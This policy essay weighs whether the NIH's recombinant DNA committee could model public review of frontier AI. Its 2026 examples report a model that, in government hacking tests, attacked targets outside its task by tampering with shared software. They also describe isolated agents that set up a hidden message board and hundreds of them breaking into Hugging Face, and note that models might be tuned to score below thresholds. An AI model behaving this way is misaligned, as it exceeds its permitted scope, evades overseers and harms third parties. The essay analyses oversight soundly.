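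Even the stronger condition might not stop a release. Suppose the committee advised against releasing a model, and the government threatened to cancel the company's contract. The company would weigh losing the contract against letting a competitor get months ahead, and might well give up the contract. Cancelling would also hurt the agencies that used the company's models, whereas NIH gave up nothing it needed when it withheld Cline's grant.

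Access to public computing is an even weaker incentive. The government runs supercomputers and gives some academics free access to AI hardware, so it could require review in return. But the leading developers own or rent far more computing power than the government would be likely to give them. The requirement would mostly affect universities and start-ups, which have less choice and generally pose less risk.

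A company's staff need security clearances to do classified work or see secret intelligence, for example about foreign spies trying to steal a model's weights. That gives officials some influence over developers that want defence business. But withholding intelligence about thieves could make a model's weights easier to steal, and a developer that sold only to consumers could ignore the threat of being denied clearances.

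Protection from lawsuits is the only one of the five that doesn't depend on a company wanting money, equipment or secrets from the government. Ball's proposal would give it to developers that private regulators had certified, and Congress could offer something similar to developers that followed a committee's advice. The effect would depend on how much developers feared being sued. A committee might have some influence even without a new law. If a company released a model against the committee's written, public advice and someone was hurt, the victim's lawyers would try to put that advice in front of a jury, much as they might have used the NIH Guidelines against a careless biotechnology company.

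Foreign developers and people who adapt downloaded models would mostly escape all of this, except perhaps the lawsuits. The best offer for the large American companies might be a sixth one, the single set of national rules they have been asking for. To provide this, Congress could override some state laws for developers that submitted to review.

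## Whether review can be done in the open

Even if the government found a benefit it could withhold from developers who refused review, those who agreed to appear before a committee would probably object to doing so in public. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met in front of reporters, campaigners and anyone else who came. Its supporters think that the open meetings, and the public members who voted in them, did the most to persuade people to accept its decisions. Doubters think nobody could review a frontier model this way, because the evidence includes trade secrets and sometimes instructions for doing harm.

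### From notice to decision

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which required the committee to meet in public, also required advance notice of meetings, detailed transcripts and a chance for the public to take part, according to the Institute of Medicine. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that Fredrickson also favored openness because he wanted to win public support for the research and avoid charges of secrecy. NIH printed the committee's transcripts in a multi-volume series, along with letters, drafts, bills and press coverage.

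Notices from 1995 show what researchers had to reveal. That January, David Curiel and Ronald Alvarez of the University of Alabama asked the committee to approve a trial in patients with ovarian cancer. NIH's notice in the Federal Register gave their names, their university and the trial's full title, which identified the virus, the gene and the kind of patient. NIH also published proposed changes to the Guidelines. It published one set of amendments for comment on February 8, the committee recommended them at its meeting on March 6 and 7, and NIH then published the final decision. The 26 days' notice before the meeting was slightly shorter than the 30 days in the 1978 procedure.

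At the meeting the chairman invited the researchers to speak, heard from the members who had studied the proposal, and called a vote. NIH's minutes recorded even routine votes, such as a vote of 20 to 0 to accept the previous minutes.

NIH also published its reasons for turning proposals away. In March 1995 the members voted 16 to 0 to defer a trial proposed by Black and Fakhrai because there was too little preclinical evidence. According to NIH's published account, the researchers had to agree on further experiments with the reviewers and bring the results back to the full committee. Other teams planning similar trials could see from this what the committee would expect.

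Comments from outside could also change NIH's plans. In July 1996 the agency proposed abolishing the committee, and it received 71 written comments from academics, companies, patient groups, ethicists and others. NIH said it prepared its revised plan, published that November, in response. The revised plan kept the committee but cut its membership from 25 to 15, and NIH (1996) promised to maintain public access to information about gene transfer trials.

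### Public members

Califano, the health secretary, ordered the enlargement that brought in most of the public members. The Congressional Research Service (1982) counts six non-biologists among the 14 members who joined in December 1978, enough to fill only about a quarter of the 25 seats. The Institute of Medicine writes that Fredrickson had proposed from the outset that a third of the members be non-scientists. That seems inconsistent with the July 1976 roster, which consisted almost entirely of scientists.

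Several scientists, including Paul Berg, protested against the change. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that lay members would not understand the science. Fredrickson had similar reservations, but he changed his mind when the new lay chairman, former congressman Ray Thornton, helped to calm the politics. Walters, who served three terms on the committee, says in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people came to see the enlarged committee as representing the range of public opinion. Walters was not a neutral observer, but his account is consistent with the fact that Congress did not return to the subject.

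Public members were a minority on the committee. By 2014 it had up to 21 voting members, and most had to be experts in relevant sciences. At least four had to know about subjects such as ethics, law or environmental safety. An AI committee that copied these rules would have outsiders who could ask awkward questions and record their dissent, but the specialists could outvote them.

### The first approved gene transfer study

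The best test of the open procedure is the trial that Rosenberg and his NIH colleagues French Anderson and Michael Blaese proposed in 1988. Rosenberg was already treating cancer patients with white blood cells taken from their own tumours. His team grew billions of these cells in the laboratory and returned them to the patient. To follow the cells inside the body, the researchers wanted to add a bacterial gene as a marker. The marker wouldn't treat anyone, but it would be the first foreign gene put into people with official approval.

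The team planned to carry the gene into the cells with a retrovirus, a type of virus that inserts its genes into a cell's DNA. They would first disable the virus so that it couldn't reproduce. Critics feared that it might combine with viruses already in the patient, start to spread again and perhaps cause cancer. The researchers couldn't get genes into mouse white blood cells by this method, so they could do only limited testing in animals. They proposed to enrol only people with advanced cancer who had about three months or less to live.

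According to Rosenberg's *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, the proposal went to NIH's human-subjects boards in June 1988, then to its biosafety committee, and in July to the national committee's gene therapy subcommittee. Each group raised major objections. Whenever the team changed the plan to satisfy one group, those that had already reviewed it had to review it again. Some lay reviewers argued that tampering with DNA was immoral. The full committee eventually approved the trial 16 to 5.

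On October 18 Wyngaarden, the NIH director, asked for a unanimous vote. Rosenberg thought this strange, since he could rarely get unanimity even within his own research group. The second vote, 13 to 0 with one abstention, came in December, after Rosenberg's team had supplied more data. Fourteen members took part, down from 21 in the earlier vote, so the totals don't show whether the five opponents had changed their minds or were absent.

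NIH officials had been wary of split votes before. In February 1984 the committee voted 9 to 5, with 4 abstentions, to relax containment from P4 to P2 for an experiment on a toxin that causes dysentery. *Watch on human experiments* (Budiansky, 1984) reported that the head of NIH's infectious disease institute, who then received the committee's advice, generally declined to act on such close votes. But unanimity never became a requirement. The committee later approved a gene therapy trial for liver cancer by 10 votes to 7, according to Pink Sheet's *RAC Narrowly Approves Liver Tumor Gene Therapy Protocol*.

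In January 1989 Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, came to the committee's next meeting with a coalition of disability rights groups. They wanted NIH to set up a separate panel of people with backgrounds in civil liberties, disability rights and occupational health to advise on the social effects of gene therapy. The Los Angeles Times article *Ethics Panel for Gene Research Rejected* reports that the members rejected the idea as "unnecessary". Rifkin then announced that he had filed a lawsuit to stop all human gene therapy experiments until NIH created the panel. He said he didn't oppose the experiments themselves: "It's the process that troubles us." NIH settled the case some months later, and Rosenberg's team treated the first patient on May 22.

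### What the open process changed

It is hard to say how much public review improved the trial, because the researchers were also answering objections from bodies that met in private. The clearest gain was the extra data they supplied after the October ruling. Wyngaarden could see from the recorded vote that a quarter of the members were unconvinced. If the committee had only sent him a letter recommending approval, he might not have asked for more data.

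But according to the Institute of Medicine, publicity also made the researchers reluctant to share some of the safety data that reviewers wanted, because they feared it would hurt their chances of publication. Rosenberg disliked secrecy in medicine. He recalls sitting in a side room at Cetus, a biotechnology company, while its staff discussed confidential work, and thinking this unseemly when cancer patients were desperate for treatments. If scientists who meant to publish everything hesitated to share data in public, companies with valuable secrets would hesitate much more.

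The process took about eleven months, from the first review boards in June to the first patient the following May. The committee's second round took up less than two of those months and Rifkin's lawsuit about four. Few patients probably lost much from the delay, since doctors were already giving the same kind of cells without the marker. Delaying a treatment that might have saved lives would have done much more harm.

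It is also not clear that openness caused the delay from the lawsuit. Rifkin could have sued over a private decision too, and might have had a better case. He argued in court that NIH's review was inadequate, and he had won an earlier suit because NIH had not followed the rules on public notice. An AI committee would be easy for opponents to challenge if it announced its meetings late or closed them without explanation.

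The open process remained slow after approval. When Rosenberg's team wanted to change the number of patients, the committee had to consider the change as an amendment to an appendix of the Guidelines. By 1990 the members were discussing a way to speed up minor changes to approved trials, according to the agenda NIH published. AI developers update their models often, so an AI committee would need a quick route for small changes from the beginning.

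An AI review body would also need a procedure for emergencies. NIH had none when its director, Bernadine Healy, allowed gene therapy for a 51-year-old woman who was dying of a brain tumour. The FDA had approved the treatment, but Healy bypassed the committee and consulted only a few leading cancer researchers. BioWorld reports that the members then voted 9 to 3, with one abstention, to base an interim procedure on her action. A developer could reasonably ask for something similar if a model needed an urgent security fix, but developers might then claim that every release is urgent.

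Nobody seems to have measured whether the 1988 process increased public trust. It didn't satisfy Rifkin, who promised to come back to every meeting, but it gave him a place to object and gave reporters a chance to check his claims. When he opposed the dysentery experiment in 1984, he warned that the work could lead to biological weapons and claimed the backing of prominent arms control experts. Paul Warnke, a former arms negotiator who headed his list of experts, told Budiansky he had only said that an official study of the implications would be useful. The committee kept trying to reach more people, and NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) list a review of public hearings it had held in different regions.

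### Company data and closed sessions

According to Walters, the first decisions about closed sessions came around 1980, when companies submitting production plans wanted the committee to keep some of the information confidential. NIH developed a standard procedure in which the committee announced a closed session and discussed the proprietary information there. Because companies came voluntarily, many would probably have stayed away if the committee had refused to protect their secrets.

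The case Rifkin won in 1984 showed the weakness of this arrangement. Steven Lindow of the University of California, Berkeley, planned to release bacteria engineered to protect plants from frost. Advanced Genetic Systems, the company sponsoring his work, submitted its own proposal for a similar experiment, and the committee scheduled a closed session to consider it. Several members asked to open as much of the discussion as possible, and NIH agreed. Rifkin argued that the committee had no good grounds for closing any of it, and that NIH had not announced the partly open session 30 days ahead. A federal appeals court ordered the committee not to hold the discussion until NIH had given proper notice and explained why any part had to be closed.

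The members who wanted more openness had a good argument, because Lindow's version of the experiment was already in public litigation and much of what people needed to know about the risk was probably not secret. Closing the whole session would have protected the company's methods, but it would also have stopped neighbours, farmers and independent ecologists from questioning the company's assumptions about where the bacteria might go. The court's requirement would suit AI well. A developer should have to justify each item it wants to keep secret, and the committee should publish the justification.

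The FDA, hospital ethics boards and local biosafety committees reviewed gene therapy trials in private, and the Institute of Medicine found that the national committee was the only body that examined a trial in public. After that committee lost its power to approve trials, the binding decisions were all made in private. When a patient died in 1999, investigators found failings in how researchers had reported serious side effects and in how the FDA had shared information with NIH. The two agencies then created a database that gave the public more access to such reports, without which open meetings are of little use.

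### Reviewing GPT-6 Astra in public

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of what an AI committee would have to discuss. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical" capability, the highest level in its safety framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers and restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities.

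The public therefore had 27 days' warning, about as much as NIH gave before the committee's March 1995 meeting. But OpenAI didn't have to publish a file of evidence, answer questions at a hearing or explain its decision to anyone who had voted against it. A committee could have used those four weeks for all of that if OpenAI had given it the evidence at the start.

Some of the evidence could be made public without harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra simulated hacking tasks before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model, without being told to, attacked targets outside the task by tampering with software that others relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs. A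 committee would learn a good deal about the model from these figures, which would give a criminal almost no help in carrying out the attack. The figures became public on September 28, more than three weeks after the release began.

Figures like these are easy to misread without details of the test. The day Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system works out unfamiliar puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are genuine, but a lay member shown only the second would get the wrong impression of how Astra compared with other models. An open meeting with outside experts present is a good place to correct that.

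Other evidence would have to stay confidential. The table gives one way to divide the evidence, but the divisions are judgements that a real committee would argue over.

| Evidence | Publish | Summarise | Show to members in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores, number of attempts, version tested, and whether safeguards were on | The kinds of harmful task the model completed | Working attack code and hazardous biological instructions |
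| Safeguards | Which uses the developer blocks, who gets exemptions, and how often testers got through | The general methods that got through | The exact wording that defeats a safeguard, until the developer has fixed it |
| Security of the weights | The standard the developer claims to meet, and who checked it | How many serious weaknesses remain, and when the developer expects to fix them | Network plans and details of unrepaired weaknesses |
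| Training methods | Broad type of training, and any use of AI to train the model | Accidents during training and what the developer changed | Code, data mixtures and other valuable techniques |

Training methods are the developer's most valuable secrets, but a committee could often do without them, because it has to judge what the finished model does. It would need them when the training itself might have caused a problem, for example by rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes. The security of the weights is harder to review in public, because the report the committee needs could also help thieves. The public could still learn whether an independent expert had inspected the company and whether the committee was satisfied.

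A workable meeting might start with the published evidence, which outside experts and the public could challenge. The members would then discuss specific items listed in the notice in closed session and return to vote in public. Each member who voted no could publish reasons, using the agreed summaries. At least some public members would have to attend the closed session, or only the specialists would see the most worrying evidence. But a public member who has seen secret material can't fully explain a vote to people outside. NIH's committee had the same problem with company data, though its secrets were mostly commercial. An AI committee would also keep some secrets for safety, and those could include the facts that changed a member's mind.

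Jordan's public register of projects would help people learn that a review was coming, but it would contain too little information for them to judge the risk.

### The Hugging Face reports

The reports on an intrusion in July 2026 show that an AI company can publish much more than doubters suggest. Between July 11 and 13, attackers broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that a group of its own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities.

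OpenAI published its account of the attack on August 26. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI, released their own reports the same day. METR's report covered a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

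A public committee could have used almost all of this material. It describes a serious failure in a company's testing, with numbers that outsiders can question and a judgement about motive that other experts can dispute. Someone trying to repeat the attack would learn little from the number of agents or messages. Having more than one report also let readers compare OpenAI's version of events with accounts from outside the company.

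The reports came a little over five weeks after OpenAI's discovery, which is reasonable for an investigation of that size but longer than the time between OpenAI's August warning about Astra and its release. The circumstances were unusually favourable to disclosure. Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident quiet, and outsiders presumably needed its cooperation to study the agents' records. Before a release there is usually no victim to raise the alarm, and a company may be the only one to know about a similar failure in its systems. Rosenberg's reviewers eventually got their safety data because the NIH director would not let the trial start without a better vote. An AI committee that had to rely on developers' goodwill would see only the evidence they were willing to show it.

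## Whether the rules followed the evidence, and fast enough

Evidence from developers would be of little use to an AI committee that couldn't change its rules in response. Supporters of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee say one of its strengths was that NIH could revise the Guidelines as scientists learned more, without waiting for Congress. In 1981 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment thought the system could serve as "a valuable precedent" for society's decisions about technological risks. Critics object that nearly all of NIH's changes loosened the rules, and they doubt that a process lasting months or years could keep up with AI.

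### The first revision

The 1976 Guidelines contained no procedure for changing them. Fredrickson recalled that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years while the science moved on. He thought part of the problem was that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could become an epidemic germ.

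NIH took two years to revise the rules. The committee started the revision in January 1977, and NIH published a complete rewrite that September. At a hearing in December, most critics complained about procedure, but some challenged particular containment levels, so NIH called more meetings of experts on viruses and plant diseases. According to Talbot, NIH published another version in July 1978. It filled 136 pages of the Federal Register and explained why NIH had turned down some of the suggestions. NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people and got 170 replies. After another hearing, the new rules took effect on January 2, 1979.

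The delay in relaxing the rules probably hurt science more than safety, because the old rules were stricter than necessary. The Office of Technology Assessment found little information on the harm to science, but it gave a few examples. Two European groups got about a year's head start on cloning the hepatitis B virus while the American rules prohibited it, and some drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment.

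### Major actions

The 1978 revision introduced a procedure of public notice, open vote and published decision that NIH had to follow for what the Guidelines called "major actions", which included exempting a class of experiments. Under NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions Under Section III-F-6*, the director could exempt only experiments that posed no significant risk to health or the environment, and had to get the committee's advice and give the public a chance to comment.

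This test put the burden of proof on scientists who wanted looser rules, but it did not require them to prove that an experiment could never do harm. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that such proof is impossible. It is usually possible to show that something causes harm, but failing to find harm shows only that it is unlikely.

NIH could take major actions fairly quickly. On November 30, 1979, it published a proposal that included lower containment for K-12 experiments. The committee's members were split over the change, but NIH issued the final version 60 days later, on January 29, 1980. Fredrickson had complained that the 1976 rules gave NIH no discretion over small changes. The 1994 edition in the Federal Register lists "minor actions" separately.

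### What NIH relaxed

Johnson and the Office of Technology Assessment give enough detail to trace the main steps.

| Date | Main changes | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most work; some low-hazard classes exempt altogether | Most no longer needed NIH's review in advance |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 work; scientists using K-12 told only their local committee about it | About 80% no longer had to file a document with NIH |
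| November 1980 | No federal registration or review if the Guidelines already set a containment level | About 97% free of federal review; about 85% allowed at the lowest containment |
| July 1981 | K-12 and a few other host organisms exempt, with exceptions | Up to about 80%, the share of studies that used K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding | No figure |

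The percentages for 1980 are the shares of experiments that NIH stopped tracking. Scientists running those experiments still had to follow the containment rules and deal with their local committees. The large exemption came in July 1981, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for it. The later text of that exemption in NIH's Guidelines still excluded experiments that needed the director's approval, and it let a local committee demand stricter containment when a laboratory grew K-12 in large quantities.

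Every step in the table loosened the rules, as critics say. The November 1980 change deserves the most criticism, because NIH stopped collecting the document that institutions had filed for the riskiest 15 to 20% of experiments. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that this essentially ended central monitoring. Institutions still had to report significant accidents and violations, but NIH had lost its best way of noticing that loosening a rule had been a mistake.

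NIH did tighten the rules when recombinant DNA was put to new uses. In April 1980 it published containment recommendations for industrial production, which called for health checks on workers in P3 plants. In 1984, according to *Watch on human experiments*, the committee voted overwhelmingly to review every proposal to put recombinant DNA into people. It acted largely because the presidential commission on bioethics had closed the year before. Neither step reversed an earlier relaxation, so they don't show how readily the members would have admitted relaxing the rules too far.

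### The evidence behind the relaxations

In June 1977, a group of 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider *E. coli* K-12. They concluded that it does not flourish in the human gut, and that no one had seen the plasmids NIH allowed spread from it to other *E. coli* there. They also concluded that it did not become harmful even when researchers used ordinary genetic methods to give it known disease-causing traits. This last finding was probably the most persuasive, because people had feared that a biologist might make K-12 harmful by accident, and researchers had now tried to do so and failed.

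Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues tested a worst case with polyoma, the most infective tumour virus known for hamsters. They needed to know how easily the virus's DNA could infect an animal without bacteria to carry it. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) reported in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was typically enough to infect a mouse, though the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

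The team also joined the viral DNA to a plasmid and put it into *E. coli*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, these bacteria caused no tumours in the test animals. If the most infective virus was harmless in this form, others probably were too. But some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections outside bacteria.

Most specialists accepted the result, but some argued that polyoma might be a special case. At one committee meeting, someone suggested repeating the experiment with several other viruses, which raised the question of how many would be enough. According to Fredrickson, opponents had sued in May 1977 to stop the study, and the court ruled for the government the following March.

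Other worries gave way to arithmetic. Newspapers had suggested that escaped bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might settle in people's intestines and upset their hormones. At a workshop in April 1980, scientists worked out how much insulin this could produce, choosing implausibly bad assumptions at each step:

1. Bacteria escape, someone swallows them, and they replace all the *E. coli* in the gut, which make up about 1% of the bacteria there.
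2. The new bacteria devote 30% of their protein production to a precursor of insulin, making about 30 micrograms.
3. The person absorbs all of it, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly.

The result was 0.6 units of insulin, about 2% of the 25 to 30 units a healthy person makes each day. The method was useful partly because it could also identify a possible exception, interferon, a protein that doctors were trying against cancer. The bacteria might release about 70 micrograms of it, the maximum daily dose in cancer treatment at the time, and nobody knew the long-term effects.

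The evidence had serious gaps. The committee's original charter had stressed the need to assess risks, but NIH did not publish a formal risk-assessment programme until 1979, after the first big relaxation of the rules. Before that it relied on conferences, on experiments that scientists had designed for other purposes, and on a few contracts. The contractors simulated laboratory spills, tested the survival of weakened bacteria in mice and human volunteers, and tracked the bacteria through sewage treatment.

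All the experiments used one genus of bacterium. In April 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that other organisms likely to be used in experiments, such as yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, might need their own assessments. Three months later NIH exempted K-12 and a few other hosts, and its later list of exemptions included both yeast and *B. subtilis*. The evidence for relaxing the rules was good for K-12 but weaker for the other organisms. The Guidelines also let each institution decide whether its staff needed medical checks, so nobody would have comprehensive records of workers' health.

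### Why the committee kept the rules compulsory

David Baltimore and Allan Campbell's proposal to make the rules voluntary gave the committee its clearest chance to go further than the evidence. It would also have lowered physical containment for most experiments. Johnson traces what happened to it:

- In April 1981 the committee discussed the proposal and asked for a special panel to review the Guidelines.
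- The panel met in June and July and didn't agree that the rules should be voluntary, though it suggested dropping the detailed rules on the membership of local committees.
- In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the committee amended. NIH published the result for comment on December 4. It was still voluntary, and it replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes and spreading drug resistance.
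- On December 7 NIH published an alternative at the request of Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the panel. Her version kept the rules compulsory for institutions that took NIH money, and some experiments still needed approval in advance.
- In February 1982 the committee chose her version, and NIH issued it in April.

Johnson records the vote but not the members' reasons. One likely reason is that NIH had exempted most K-12 work the previous July. Making the rules voluntary would therefore have given little extra freedom to scientists doing harmless experiments. It would mostly have benefited those doing riskier work, such as cloning toxin genes, which nobody had shown to be safe.

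Some members also disliked the voluntary arrangement that already covered companies. In May 1979 the committee voted 9 to 6, with 6 abstentions, in favour of making the rules compulsory for institutions without NIH funding, but the health secretary kept the scheme voluntary. At a meeting in June 1980 Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She thought the committee was approving projects without having any authority over them.

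This episode counts against the claim that the committee simply gave way to scientists. In December it published a draft that would have made compliance voluntary, and two months later its members rejected that approach by a large majority. Public notice gave them time to compare the two versions.

### Evidence that points the other way

Biologists' main fear became less plausible as they gained experience. K-12 was reassuring because it did badly outside the laboratory. The evidence on AI in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra's hacking tests and the Hugging Face break-in, has mostly made fears about AI more plausible. Unlike K-12, OpenAI's agents kept working after they got out.

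Delay is more dangerous when a hazard is growing, because the rules are too weak until the committee acts. When a hazard turns out to be smaller than people thought, delay leaves scientists with unnecessary rules for longer. The two-year wait for the 1978 revision was a nuisance, but an equally long wait for a rule on AI agents could be disastrous.

An AI committee would also face harder politics. NIH started with strict rules, and scientists asked for them to be loosened. Developers have already released very capable models, so an AI committee would mostly be asking companies to accept new limits on products they already sell. It might still need to relax some rules, because some fears about AI will probably turn out to be exaggerated too.

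Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that specific requirements for frontier AI are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and adding more detailed rules over time. Their advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices.

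NIH did nearly the opposite, beginning with a long, detailed code and simplifying it later. Fredrickson contrasts this with the British approach, which started with minimum rules and built on them case by case. The American code also covered only one technique, so biologists could fuse cells from different species and mix their DNA without falling under the Guidelines. The Scientist's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes how the committee later had to adjust as biotechnologists found new ways of making DNA and getting it into cells. An AI rule written around one training method could become outdated in the same way. A committee that met regularly would be well suited to interpreting broad principles, but developers would need some reason to accept its interpretations.

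### How far AI could move during a rule change

The research group METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, they grow during a rule change by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. With a six-month delay and a four-month doubling time, that factor is 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.8. If a committee wrote a rule for models that could do eight-hour tasks, models could do tasks of about 23 hours, or almost three working days, by the time the rule took effect.

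The doubling time of AI time horizons is uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. More recently, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. Over six months, horizons would grow by a factor of about 4.1 at METR's faster rate and 1.9 at its slower one.

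The committee's actual timetables give a more realistic range of delays than a single assumed delay. Each delay in the table runs from the published proposal to the published final version. The last two rows cover the later changes to gene therapy review and use dates from NIH (2016) and NIH (2019).

| Change to the Guidelines | Time taken | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 89 days |
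|---|---|---|---|
| First full revision, 1977–78 | 15 months | 13 times | 34 times |
| Lower containment for K-12, 1979–80 | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Gottesman's version, 1981–82 | 4½ months | 2.2 times | 2.9 times |
| Revision of 2016 | 5 months | 2.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Revision of 2019 | 8 months | 4.2 times | 7.1 times |

These times leave out work done before the proposals. The committee first discussed Baltimore and Campbell's idea a year before NIH issued Gottesman's version, long enough for horizons to grow eightfold if they double every four months. Some changes took much longer. According to the Federal Register, a working group took up draft rules for research with plants and animals in the summer of 1987, but the notice describing this work did not appear until July 1994.

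The growth figures should not be taken too literally. In March 2026 METR corrected a problem that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter, and in May it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models had reached that limit by then, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. A longer horizon also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. A model that can do three days of routine programming may be no better at designing a weapon than one with a shorter horizon, while a sudden improvement in hacking might hardly change a model's overall horizon. A rule requiring developers to publish their test results would not become outdated just because models improved.

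### Ways to close the gap

An interim power would let the official the committee advises tighten a rule immediately. The change might last 90 days while the committee published it, heard objections and voted. It would lapse unless the committee confirmed it. If tightening a rule this way took a week, horizons that double every four months would grow only about 4% in that time. Proposals to loosen a rule could still go through the full procedure, since delaying them would do less harm.

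In 1976 Fredrickson issued the Guidelines before NIH had finished a statement of their environmental impact, although lawyers warned that this might break environmental law. He went ahead because scientists were starting to ignore the voluntary agreements from Asilomar and towns were threatening rules of their own. NIH didn't finish the statement until October 1977, and in the meantime the Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. An AI committee's interim powers should therefore have a clear legal basis before anyone needs to use them.

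Automatic triggers would work faster still for dangers that the committee expected. It could decide in public that any model scoring above a certain level on a hacking test must have stronger security, and the requirement would then apply without another vote. The NIH Guidelines used similar measurable limits, such as the 10-litre threshold for large cultures. But a trigger depends on its test, and METR's difficulty with long tasks shows how quickly models can outgrow a test. Developers might also train a model to score just below the threshold. Triggers would also miss dangers the committee did not expect, and it probably would not have expected 1,200 agents to set up their own message board.

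Standing subcommittees would help speed up drafting. The committee's gene therapy group had its questions for researchers ready years before the first trial, while the panel on the voluntary proposal was formed only after the argument had started. A permanent subcommittee on cyberattacks could keep draft rules ready and update them as new test results came in. Changes would still need public notice and a vote by the full committee, so even with a finished draft, a change might take about two months, as the K-12 one did.

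The interim power would probably help most, because it is the only one of these measures that deals quickly with a danger nobody foresaw. It would also be the easiest to abuse, since an official could use it to punish a company or renew a temporary rule indefinitely. Allowing only one renewal and requiring officials to publish the evidence would reduce that risk. The committee would also need regular reports on models it had already judged safe. NIH gave up most of its equivalent reports in 1980, when the evidence suggested that recombinant DNA was becoming less worrying, and an AI committee would have much less reason to do the same.

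## Whether the committee was independent of the field

Nearly every change to the Guidelines made work easier for the scientists who had to follow them, and most of the people who voted on the changes were also scientists. Critics call this capture. But biologists turned out to be right about most of the hazards, so an independent committee would often have agreed with them. To prove capture, critics have to show that people with no stake in the research would have set stricter rules on the same evidence.

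Nobody can rerun the votes with different members, so the proof has to be indirect. Any of these would count towards it:

- Scientists who did this research, or hoped to, held most of the votes.
- The field or its main funder decided which questions the committee discussed.
- The committee rarely refused a proposal or insisted on changes.
- Members voted on work in which they or their colleagues had an interest.
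- The field gained from decisions that the evidence didn't support.

### NIH's two jobs

Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright, who both wrote histories of the controversy, criticised the Asilomar conference as insular and said it assumed that science could stay out of politics and regulate itself. Critics make a similar complaint about the committee, and their first objection is to the agency that ran it.

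NIH both funded recombinant DNA research and oversaw it, and its director, Fredrickson, was not well placed to judge the field because he saw it as his job to defend it. He wanted the research to go ahead. According to the National Library of Medicine, he thought that Congress and local governments threatened to stifle it with inflexible laws or conflicting restrictions. He estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters praises him for protecting scientific freedom.

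The two jobs overlapped most in 1988, because Rosenberg, Anderson and Blaese all worked for NIH. An NIH committee reviewed their gene transfer study, and the NIH director, Wyngaarden, decided whether it could start. He made his own staff come back with more data, but the arrangement did not require him to.

Walters thought combining the two jobs had worked reasonably well. By his account, Fredrickson briefed the members regularly and allowed them "complete independence" in their work. But he suggested that future committees might report to a Cabinet secretary or to an independent agency devoted to ethically responsible research.

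### Who defined the risk, and who gained

Park and Thacher argued in 1977 that experts' estimates of a hazard depend partly on how optimistic they are about technology and on their own stake in it. If they were right, a committee of biologists could have favoured the field even if every member was honest. Biologists dominated the early discussions. When the National Academy of Sciences held a forum on recombinant DNA research in March 1977, Krimsky was the only social scientist on its 20-person panel.

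The committee's balance improved later. Brown, in *Zooming Through Review*, counts 14 scientists and nine public representatives under Harold Varmus, who ran NIH in the 1990s. If the public members had voted together, they would have needed only three scientists for a majority. But Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, describes the committee as the centrepiece of scientific "self-regulation", with members drawn primarily from universities.

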